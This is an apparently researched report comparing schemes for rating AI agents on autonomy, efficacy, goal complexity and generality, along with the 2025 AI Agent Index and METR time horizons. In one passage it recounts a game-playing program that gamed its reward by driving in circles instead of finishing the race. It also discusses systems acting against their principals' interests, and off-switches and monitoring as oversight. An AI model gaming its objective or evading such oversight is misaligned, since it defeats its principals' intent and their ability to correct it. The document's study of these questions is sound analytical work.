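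The mail alert and the business agent score the same on initiative, although the alert changes an icon and the agent settles a complaint. Both start work without a request from their principal, but only in response to incoming mail. Unlike the 1995 travel assistant, neither infers an unstated need.

### The same four on the new scales

An autonomy level makes sense only for a stated job, so the table gives the job as well.

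| System | Job | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail alert | Dealing with a person's email | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Chat assistant | Helping its user research and write a report | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Coding agent | Taking a software fault from report to accepted fix | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| Business agent | Answering a shop's customer email | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 12 |

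The chat assistant and the coding agent get the same scores for goal complexity and generality, assuming they run on the same model. G.4 requires success in most domains of human cognitive work, so a strict rater might give both G.3 instead. That would lower both totals by one but wouldn't change the order of the four systems on any dimension.

The two methods disagree most about the mail alert and the chat assistant. The mail alert does better on the classic list because it runs unattended, notices changes and responds to them promptly. On the new scales, the chat assistant ties with it on efficacy and scores higher on everything else. These scales have no separate dimension for timeliness, but two of the four cover the difficulty and range of a system's work, which are not counted on the classic list.

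The two methods also rate the mail alert's autonomy differently. Wooldridge and his colleagues called xbiff autonomous because it works without help. Here it gets A.1, because noticing new mail is a small part of dealing with it. If the job were only to watch for mail, xbiff would reach A.5, as a thermostat does when its one task is the whole job.

The alert's efficacy rating is odd for a different reason. Changing an icon has about the smallest impact possible, but it affects the outside world through the person who sees it, so the environment counts as mediated and xbiff rates E.2. That is the same level as ChatGPT-3.5 and higher than AlphaGo, which rates E.1. AlphaGo therefore doesn't rank clearly above a mail alert. The same fault in the efficacy scale puts a toy robot that nudges wooden blocks above ChatGPT-3.5.

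The ranking of the coding agent and the business agent also changes. The business agent is ahead on the classic list because it communicates with other agents and responds whenever an email arrives. On the new scales it has more autonomy, but the coding agent has higher goal complexity and generality, so neither ranks clearly above the other. If the shop cut the link to the delivery firm's agent and had staff chase missing parcels as unusual cases, the business agent would stop meeting two of the classic conditions, but its profile on the new scales could stay the same.

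The chat assistant and the business agent both total 12, though they differ on every dimension. The assistant can plan almost anything but can't carry out its plans, while the business agent can do a few modest tasks without help. Their scores on the classic list are far apart, which is at least a reason not to report the total alone.

The coding agent's lack of initiative, which agrees with Presgraves's idle-period scores for Claude Code, has no effect on its profile.

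The two schemes without numbered levels can only rank these systems, and their rankings differ by dimension. The chat assistant and the coding agent come first on adaptability and the mail alert comes last, but the mail alert ranks above the chat assistant on timely response. The business agent comes first on directness of impact because it sends money without a person in between. On underspecification, it ranks below the coding agent because the shop has set out most of the procedure in advance.

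A system's settings can affect its profile as much as its design does. If the programmer lets the coding agent's changes go live as soon as they pass the tests, the agent's autonomy rises to A.4. Its efficacy also rises to E.4 if the rater treats lasting damage to a live service like damage in a physical environment. The agent then scores 4 on every dimension, clearly above the business agent. If the programmer instead insists on approving every command, the coding agent's autonomy falls to A.2. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe profiles as dynamic for this reason, and a profile is hard to interpret without knowing the system's settings.

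### Entry tests in the 2025 AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues had to turn matters of degree into yes-or-no questions, because a product is either in the 2025 AI Agent Index or not. They began with 95 candidates and judged them as of 31 December 2025. A product had to pass all four tests of agency to be included. The table applies those tests to the same four systems, and the answers are again those of this report's author.

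| Test | What it requires | Mail alert | Chat assistant | Coding agent | Business agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Does most tasks alone and asks for input on critical decisions | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Goal complexity | Makes at least three tool calls by itself from a high-level task | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Environmental interaction | Has write access to a computer and chooses its own tools | No | No | Yes | Yes |
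| Generality | Handles under-specified instructions and adapts to new tasks | No | Yes | Yes | Narrowly |

These thresholds are much easier to check than the levels they stand for. It is easier to count three tool calls than to agree on whether a goal is "intermediate". However, a low threshold does little to distinguish the systems above it. The chat assistant passes the goal-complexity test with three web searches, and a coding agent that works for a day passes the same test.

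A product that only talks to its user fails the write-access requirement, however persuasive it is, because Staufer and colleagues contrast direct interaction with "merely conversing". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would still give it some efficacy, since its words can influence what people do.

The generality test combines adapting to new tasks with handling underspecification, which was a separate dimension in the 2023 scheme by Chan and colleagues. But a program that repairs only one kind of database might work from a complaint as vague as "it's slow today", and so handle a lot of underspecification with hardly any generality. The goal-complexity test also requires a product to work without step-by-step instructions, so the same ability counts twice.

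Products also had to pass tests of practicality, including one for general-purpose use. That test excludes systems confined to one field, so generality counts twice. A Waymo car would fail it, even though its levels have the highest sum of the four published profiles. Claude Code passed, although Anthropic advertises it for coding, because people can use code to do many other things. The business agent described above would probably fail if a shop submitted it alone. Staufer and colleagues listed the platforms companies use to build such agents and assessed the most capable agent a customer could readily set up.

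The index describes social ability but doesn't require it, so a product with no way to contact another agent could still be included. For each product, Staufer and colleagues recorded whether it tells people that it is an AI, how websites can identify it, and which standards it supports for connecting to tools and other agents. Of the 30 products, 20 supported MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools. Only six, all business platforms, supported A2A, a standard for connecting agents to each other. For 21 products, they found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the product is an AI.

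### What the index found about autonomy

Staufer and colleagues rated autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles, which runs from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only observes. Most products covered a range of levels.

| Kind of product | Number in the index | Typical levels |
|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | L1 to L3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | L4 to L5 |
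| Business agents | 13 | L1 to L2 while someone designs the agent with AI help, often L3 to L5 once it is running |

The main versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT carried out one set of actions and then waited for the user's next message. The level could still vary widely within a single product, since ordinary chat was at L1 and "deep research", which works on a question for much longer, was at L3 to L5. ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites for its user, was at L2 to L4 and asked for approval before sensitive steps such as paying.

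Browser agents gave users less control. Once someone gave Perplexity's Comet or Browser Use a task, they couldn't easily intervene until it finished. Comet was at L4 to L5, which reflects how Perplexity designed the product. It doesn't show that Comet could do harder work than ChatGPT Agent.

The business products had the clearest split between setup and operation. HubSpot's Breeze is at L1 to L3 while a person sets up an agent, choosing its triggers, its tools and the actions that need approval. Once the agent is running, a database change can trigger it, and it can work at L5 without anyone approving its actions. Breeze requires approval by default, so the company using it decides whether its agents reach L5. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop an agent in four products, including Breeze, although an emergency off-switch is supposed to be the one power an observer keeps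 at L5.

These findings fit the comparison above, in which the business agent has the highest autonomy of the four systems but only modest goal complexity. In one caption, Staufer and colleagues call browser agents and deployed business agents "the most agentic" because they reach L5 autonomy, although by their own entry tests autonomy is only one of four things that make a product agentic.

### How reliable the ratings are

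Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields for each of 30 products, or 1,350 in all. At least one other annotator reviewed each entry, and the annotators resolved discrepancies in 37 fields (2.7%) through discussion.

However, most of the fields have nothing to do with agency. They include the product's price, its release date and the developer's place of incorporation, and careful people seldom disagree about those. Only one of the 45 fields gives the level of autonomy, so the index contains 30 autonomy ratings. The 37 discrepancies could include all of these ratings or none of them. Staufer and colleagues don't break the discrepancies down by field, so the total is almost no evidence of whether two people would give the same product the same level.

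The procedure wasn't designed to test that. Each annotator handled certain categories of fields for all the products, which should keep the standard consistent across products. But a reviewer checking an existing answer for mistakes is more likely to accept it than to arrive at it independently. The annotators also based their ratings on public documents and demonstrations and ran no experiments. They asked the developers for corrections, but the developers of only four of the 30 products sent substantive comments.

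Ranges make disagreement even harder to see. The entry for Claude Code is L1 to L4, because its planning mode works much like a chatbot while its automatic-approval mode lets it take many steps alone. This range is accurate, but it covers four of the five levels, so two other raters would both accept it even if one thought the product was usually at L2 and the other thought it was usually at L4.

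A proper test would give two raters the same description of each system, including its tools, its settings and the job, and have them score it separately. The usual way to report the result is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each rater puts 24 of 30 products at L4 and the other six at L2. If they had assigned those levels at random, they would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the raters agree on 26 products, or 87%, kappa is only about 0.58. For scales with several levels, weighted kappa counts a disagreement between L2 and L5 as worse than one between L4 and L5.

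Nobody seems to have published such a test for any of the graded schemes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report no second set of raters for their four profiles, and the ratings of the four systems above lack one too. Those ratings suggest where people would disagree. The mail alert could be rated A.1 or A.5 depending on the job, and the coding agent's efficacy rating depends on which type of environment a live computer service belongs to. Better wording could fix both problems, but it would help less with "success" in most cognitive domains, where raters may have different standards.

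The classic list has the same problem. Two raters could easily agree that the coding agent perceives its environment but disagree about whether it responds "in good time", because Wooldridge and Jennings set no time limit. With only two possible answers, the raters would also agree fairly often by chance.

### Time horizons

Tests of what agents can do avoid some of these problems, because a program either fixes a fault or doesn't. The best-known figure of this kind is the time horizon published by the research group METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes.

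METR first estimates how long experts need for each task in a large set, mostly by paying people to do them. It then runs the agent on the tasks and fits a curve for its chance of success. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, the curve has the form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

The value of *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, but the chance of success is always one half when *t* equals *h*. If *b* is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours. The curve is an average, and success rates on individual tasks can be far from it. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

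A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete. METR explicitly rejects reading it as the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so one with a 40-hour horizon doesn't need a working week to finish. Because it measures difficulty, the horizon is closest to goal complexity in the OpenAI scheme, where a goal is more complex if it would be more challenging for a human. It also reflects independent execution, since the agent has to succeed without help.

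One objection to measuring complexity by human time is that simple work can also take people a long time. METR's definition of a task deals with this. It doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. Adding up 2,000 numbers would earn little credit for the same reason. METR's typical long task is more like repairing a complicated system in which each fix exposes a new fault.

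The horizon measures little of the other dimensions. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so they don't measure generality. They are well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check, so they don't cover much of underspecification. They also don't test whether an agent can get what it needs from other people, and METR gives this omission as one reason why a long horizon doesn't mean that AI can take over a whole job.

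### Current horizons and their uncertainty

By early 2026 the best models were near the limit of METR's older tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of over a year of progress if horizons double every four months. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the exact figure literally, because the set contained few very long tasks. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

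*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with a new set that includes much longer tasks. The main result, as reported by The Information (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), is that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

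The update also included work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single figure of one working week would not show these weaknesses. They are one reason to hesitate over G.4 for the coding agent above, although designing tests of AI is a rather specialised part of human cognitive work.

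ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how far METR's results depend on the human completion times, which METR had treated as exactly known. Some of these times came from only a few successful attempts, and for some tasks no person had succeeded. An error in the times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more reliable than any one model's horizon, at least with respect to this source of error.

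In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 systems to test whether the time a task takes humans is a good guide to its difficulty for AI. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the systems. Above that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. So even a measure in hours, which looks far more exact than GC.3 or GC.4, doesn't have equal steps.

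### Measures from real use

The tasks people give agents at work are more varied and less tidy than the fixed set in a benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-style horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. By the OpenAI ratio, a model with an estimated horizon of 33 hours would have a horizon of about one hour on real work.

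Messy work may not explain the whole gap. Naam estimated the models' horizons from their scores on a general index of capabilities, rather than using horizons METR had measured directly, so an error in the conversion would change the ratio. The staff's tasks may also have been unusually hard, since people inside an AI company may save their hardest problems for its newest model. Still, a 33-fold error would be very large, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

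Internal horizons are closest to independent execution because they show how reliably an agent completes the work people actually give it. They are a better guide to this than benchmark horizons, but harder to compare between companies, whose staff do different work. Neither kind of horizon measures autonomy on the user-role scale.

| Measure | What it records | Closest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | How long a person would need for the hardest tasks an agent completes at a set success rate | Goal complexity in the OpenAI scheme, with part of independent execution |
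| Horizon from internal use | The same for tasks that staff give to an agent | Independent execution |
| User-role level | How much the product involves its user | Autonomy as a design decision |

The systems scored above show the difference between autonomy and horizon. The business agent has high autonomy because it can work all day without anyone approving a step, but it has a very short horizon because each email might take a person five minutes. The coding agent may be able to do a week's work, but it will have low autonomy if its user requires approval for every command.

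A usage-based measure of autonomy would add up those approvals, all corrections and all human takeovers, then divide the total by the amount of work done. It would describe a particular deployment rather than a model, so two teams using the same coding agent could get very different results. It would also come closest to the 1995 condition that an agent works without direct intervention, if it also counted interventions by other programs.

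## Why the lists differ

The classic list and the graded schemes differ mainly because they were written for different readers. Wooldridge and Jennings wrote in 1995 for people who wanted to design and build agents. The graded schemes are largely for people who have to anticipate what agents might do, assign responsibility for it, or decide how closely to supervise them.

### What builders needed to know

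The 1995 survey by Wooldridge and Jennings covers theories of agents, architectures for building them and languages for programming them. For a builder, each property on the classic list is a requirement, and some requirements conflict. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, describes how researchers tried to build agents that were both reactive and pro-active. Reactive designs, such as those of Rodney Brooks, linked situations directly to actions, which made them fast but poor at long-term strategy. Deliberative designs reasoned from a model of the world and were often too slow to keep up with changes in it. By the 1990s, complex robots usually combined the two. TouringMachines, a 1992 design, had one layer for quick reactions, another for planning, and a third to manage conflicts between them.

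Giving agents social ability was a different task, because they had to communicate with one another. A research programme launched around 1990 with American defence funding concluded that agents need three kinds of shared language: a format for writing down knowledge, an agreed vocabulary, and a set of message types such as KQML.

Wooldridge and Jennings don't explain why their list leaves out impact, but builders had little need to list it. An engineer who connects a program to a valve or a bank account already knows what the program can affect, while someone who buys the program, regulates it or lives near the valve may not.

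### Systems that developers don't fully control

Chan and colleagues chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control how their systems behave. They quote a review that defines algorithms as "basically instructions fed to a computer". They accept this definition as accurate for many purposes, but argue that it hides how learning systems can produce outcomes nobody foresaw.

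They also distinguish agency from bugs. In one of their examples, a program trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners left the course and drove in circles indefinitely, getting a high score without finishing the race. The program did what its training rewarded, so looking for a coding error would not have helped. This concern explains why they include underspecification as a dimension. The more a designer leaves the method open, the less the designer can predict what the system will do.

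One objection to calling software an agent is that it excuses the software's makers from responsibility. Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the human decisions and labour behind these systems. Chan and colleagues share the concern but argue instead that people who think AI agency is impossible won't notice when they are giving up their own. They separate agency from responsibility, and point out that courts can hold employers liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because an employee can also be sued or dismissed. Responsibility for harm caused by software has to be divided entirely among people.

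### Principal-agent theory

The employment comparison is related to principal-agent theory, one of the sources of the 2023 dimensions. To illustrate the theory, suppose a homeowner sells a house through an estate agent, who will earn 2% of the price.

1. The owner delegates the sale, because the estate agent knows the market better.
2. The estate agent deals with buyers directly. Chan and colleagues connect acting on a principal's behalf with directness of impact.
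3. The owner asks for a good price but doesn't say how to get one, which corresponds to underspecification.
4. The sale may take months, and the first asking price affects later offers. This corresponds to long-term planning.
5. The owner and the estate agent have different incentives. Suppose another month of work would add £10,000 to the price. The owner would keep £9,800 of this and the estate agent would get £200. If the month's work costs the estate agent £500, the estate agent would rather sell now.
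6. The owner has less information, and so can't tell whether "take this offer" is honest advice.

Goal-directedness, the remaining dimension, has no counterpart in the passage on principal-agent theory, which takes for granted that both parties have goals.

The trouble comes from differences in incentives and information between an agent and its principal. An estate agent with the same incentives as the owner could have complete freedom and do no harm. Chan and colleagues mention these differences, but their scheme includes neither as a dimension. Suppose one trading program learned to maximise its clients' profits and another to maximise the number of trades. Both could receive the same ratings, though the second is much more likely to lose its clients money. The scheme therefore measures how freely a system can act against its principal's interests, but not how likely it is to do so. That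 is reasonable for a measure of agency, but a serious gap for anyone trying to anticipate harm.

An owner can respond by changing the estate agent's commission, checking the agent's work, or keeping the final decision. Changing the commission is equivalent to changing the objective a system learns to pursue. Chan and colleagues warn that the right objective is difficult to specify, and that a system trained on it may still behave differently in a new environment. Supervising the system and limiting what it may do therefore matter more.

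Principal-agent theory may also explain why the power to refuse, part of the 1995 definition of autonomy, disappeared. A builder in the 1990s could value this power because it protected an agent's owner from requests by other people's agents. A principal worried about losing control would see a system that can refuse as another risk. However, none of the authors gives this explanation.

### Assigning responsibility and setting oversight

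Shavit and colleagues use their imaginary cheesecake assistant to show how hard it can be to assign blame. The user notices the plane ticket to Japan only when it is too late for a refund. Four parties could have prevented the purchase:

- The model's developer could have made it more reliable.
- The company that built the assistant could have required approval for purchases.
- The user could have decided not to let an unreliable system spend money.
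- The airline could have required a human to confirm the booking.

When an AI agent causes harm, its developer, deployer and user can each blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, so that somebody always has a reason to prevent it. They propose that society agree on baseline practices for each party. People could then ask, after an accident, who had failed to follow those practices.

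This purpose fits their view that no clear line separates agents from systems such as GPT-4. If duties applied only to "agents", a company could avoid them by calling its product a chatbot. Treating agenticness as a matter of degree prevents this, although somebody still has to decide how much agenticness triggers each duty.

The white paper's list of components may matter less than later authors assume. In a footnote, Shavit and colleagues write that many or all of their practices apply under many other definitions of an agent. For example, requiring approval for expensive purchases makes sense however one defines goal complexity.

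The levels matter more to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who want oversight to match a system's profile. Without levels, they argue, regulators might apply the same standard to very different agents, which would burden harmless ones or leave dangerous ones poorly supervised. The table shows the kinds of oversight they suggest.

| Dimension | Towards the low end | Towards the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Periodic review | Continuous monitoring, with a way to override the agent |
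| Efficacy | Basic controls, if the agent works only in a simulation | Thorough safety measures and impact assessments, if it acts on the physical world |
| Goal complexity | Checking output against instructions, such as an agent's summaries against human ones | Methods for supervising work that people can't easily judge, or for examining the agent's internal reasoning |
| Generality | Rules for a single field | Rules that apply across several fields |

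The rows can lead to conflicting recommendations. A program that plays Go against itself unsupervised could be at A.4 for autonomy, which would warrant continuous monitoring, but at E.1 for efficacy, which would warrant basic controls. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give no general rule for such cases. They do accept full autonomy for some systems whose effects are wholly contained, which suggests that efficacy should count for more here. That seems right, since a Go program doesn't need continuous monitoring.

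### Who cites the classic list

The classic list may have had no direct influence on the three graded schemes. Chan and colleagues don't cite Wooldridge and Jennings in their discussion of earlier work on agency. The white paper by Shavit and colleagues has 63 references, and none is to the 1995 article. Its reference list includes the 2023 paper by Chan and colleagues twice, once apparently by mistake as the source for level 3 driving.

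Kasirzadeh and Gabriel know the older field better. They cite Franklin and Graesser and several works by Wooldridge, but they don't cite the 1995 article in their discussion of definitions. Of those who have proposed dimensions since 2023, Bent engages with it most directly.

Verdicts such as "split" and "dropped" are therefore based on what the terms mean, not on evidence that anyone deliberately revised the old list. The resemblance between pro-activeness and goal-directedness could come from shared sources such as Russell and Norvig, or from people noticing the same thing independently.

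### The charge of reinvention

If researchers are rediscovering the same properties, some of the new work may be wasted. Botti, who works on multi-agent systems, argues that "agentic AI" and "multiagentic" are new names for intelligent agents and multi-agent systems. He also finds the phrase "agentic AI agents" redundant. He fears that newcomers will overlook decades of research, repeat old mistakes, and credit today's companies with inventing ideas from the 1990s.

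Botti's main examples come from industry. An IBM article describes agentic AI as a framework and AI agents as the building blocks within it. Its example is a home energy system that coordinates separate agents for the thermostat, the lights and the appliances. Botti replies that this is an ordinary multi-agent system. IBM itself had published a scale of agency in 1996.

Bădică and colleagues agree that the new terms are essentially buzzwords. When they compare classic and language-model agents, they use the classic list as the core properties of both.

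Both papers concede that the technology has changed. Botti contrasts language models with an older agent that had only a fixed library of plans. A language model can take an instruction nobody prepared it for, break it into steps and write code to carry them out. He calls this a leap in capability and says it has made agents much more general-purpose.

According to Bădică and colleagues, builders gave up formal guarantees in return. In a classic system, a designer could write rules in formal logic, such as that an agent must pay a fee if it enters a park. The designer could then prove that certain bad outcomes, such as gridlock, would never happen if every agent followed the rules. A designer using a language model might instead write "never cause harm" in the instructions, but it is practically impossible to know exactly how the model will interpret "harm". Bădică and colleagues conclude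 that the field is building "a new kind of wheel", which is more flexible than the old one but fails in ways people are still discovering.

This concession weakens the charge more than they acknowledge. A designer who can prove that a system will stay within certain limits has less need to estimate what it might do. Without such a proof, people need other ways to judge how much the system can do unsupervised and how much damage it could cause. The change in technology therefore helps explain why people now want to know different things about these systems.

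Botti doesn't discuss any of the three graded schemes, and his remedy of calling an agent an agent wouldn't replace them. Suppose one assistant can refund a customer £50 and another can move a pension fund's entire savings. Both could have all four classic properties and so count as agents. That label wouldn't help a regulator decide which one needs a human to approve its actions. Degrees and impact help answer such questions, which Wooldridge and Jennings didn't ask.

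That reply works against the 1995 list, but less well against the older field as a whole. IBM had already graded agents by authority, and Botti points to earlier research on "adjustable autonomy", in which an agent's independence can vary. Starting from that work would have saved some effort in developing the newer graded schemes.

The old vocabulary was less settled than Botti suggests. He writes that the field has long had clear definitions, and uses a thermostat as a simple example of an agent. But Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge write in their 1998 roadmap, which he cites, that a thermostat is not an agent.

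The charge is strongest where agents deal with each other. For example, Shavit and colleagues leave open how to ensure that deployers can switch off any sub-agents an agent starts. Researchers on multi-agent systems have studied related problems for decades, including how agents can negotiate for their owners and use measures of trust and reputation to choose whom to deal with. That work is easy to miss in a scheme that has no entry for social ability. La Malfa and colleagues make a similar complaint about today's multi-agent software.

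### Whether "agent" is still a useful word

Bent is more concerned about whether readers can still learn anything from the word "agent" than about who had the ideas first. She compares two papers from the same AI conference. In one, the agents are language models linked together to make medical decisions. In the other, they are programs that learn by trial and error to play hide and seek and find treasure. Companies also define the word differently. Anthropic requires a language model to direct its own process and use of tools, while LangChain, which makes software for building agents, requires only that a language model decide an application's control flow. AlphaGo would meet neither definition because it isn't a language model.

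According to Bent, this causes practical problems. Benchmark designers build in their own assumptions about what an agent is, so results are hard to compare, and policymakers may adopt a definition that researchers have already abandoned. She proposes setting minimum requirements for being an agent and then rating whatever meets them on five dimensions. She considers the objection that a stricter definition could exclude valuable research, and replies that the current broad usage does more harm. She doesn't expect to enforce the scheme but hopes people will adopt it because it is useful.

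More dimensions help a reader who knows the scheme. Five dimensions with three levels each give 3⁵ = 243 possible profiles. A full set of ratings identifies one of them, while "agentic" could refer to any. If the two conference papers each included a profile, nobody would need to decide which paper used "agent" correctly.

But every new scheme also adds terms that people can confuse with existing ones. Bent rates an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner's autonomy as "intermediate" because it works alone for long periods and recovers from basic faults. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use "intermediate autonomy" to mean that a system needs its principal's input on critical decisions. A vacuum cleaner that only has to clean the floor rarely needs such input, so it would probably rate higher on their scale. A buyer who saw only the words "intermediate autonomy" could easily misjudge how much attention a product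 needs.

Researchers don't even use the same name for the overall idea. Bent writes that she is introducing the term "agenticness", but Shavit and colleagues had used it in 2023, in a paper she cites. She also describes a nonprofit group that adopted Shavit and colleagues' definition but called it "agenticity". Chan and colleagues say "agency", a word Bent avoids because of its philosophical associations. Agreement on the idea's dimensions seems unlikely when researchers who read each other's work name it differently.

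Bent recommends that researchers state which dimensions they mean and to what degree. They should also name the scheme they are using, since the same label can mean different things in different schemes. With that addition, her advice is sound and would help even if nobody agreed on a definition of "agent".

The ambiguity would matter most in law. Chan and colleagues suggest that society might agree on a threshold of agency and forbid systems above it in sectors such as health care, finance and the military. Their scheme has no rule for combining its dimensions, so a company could point to whichever dimension made its product look least agentic. A narrower rule would be harder to evade. For example, a hospital regulator could forbid any program from changing a patient's dose without a clinician's approval. This rule depends only on directness of impact and could be written without the word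 "agent".
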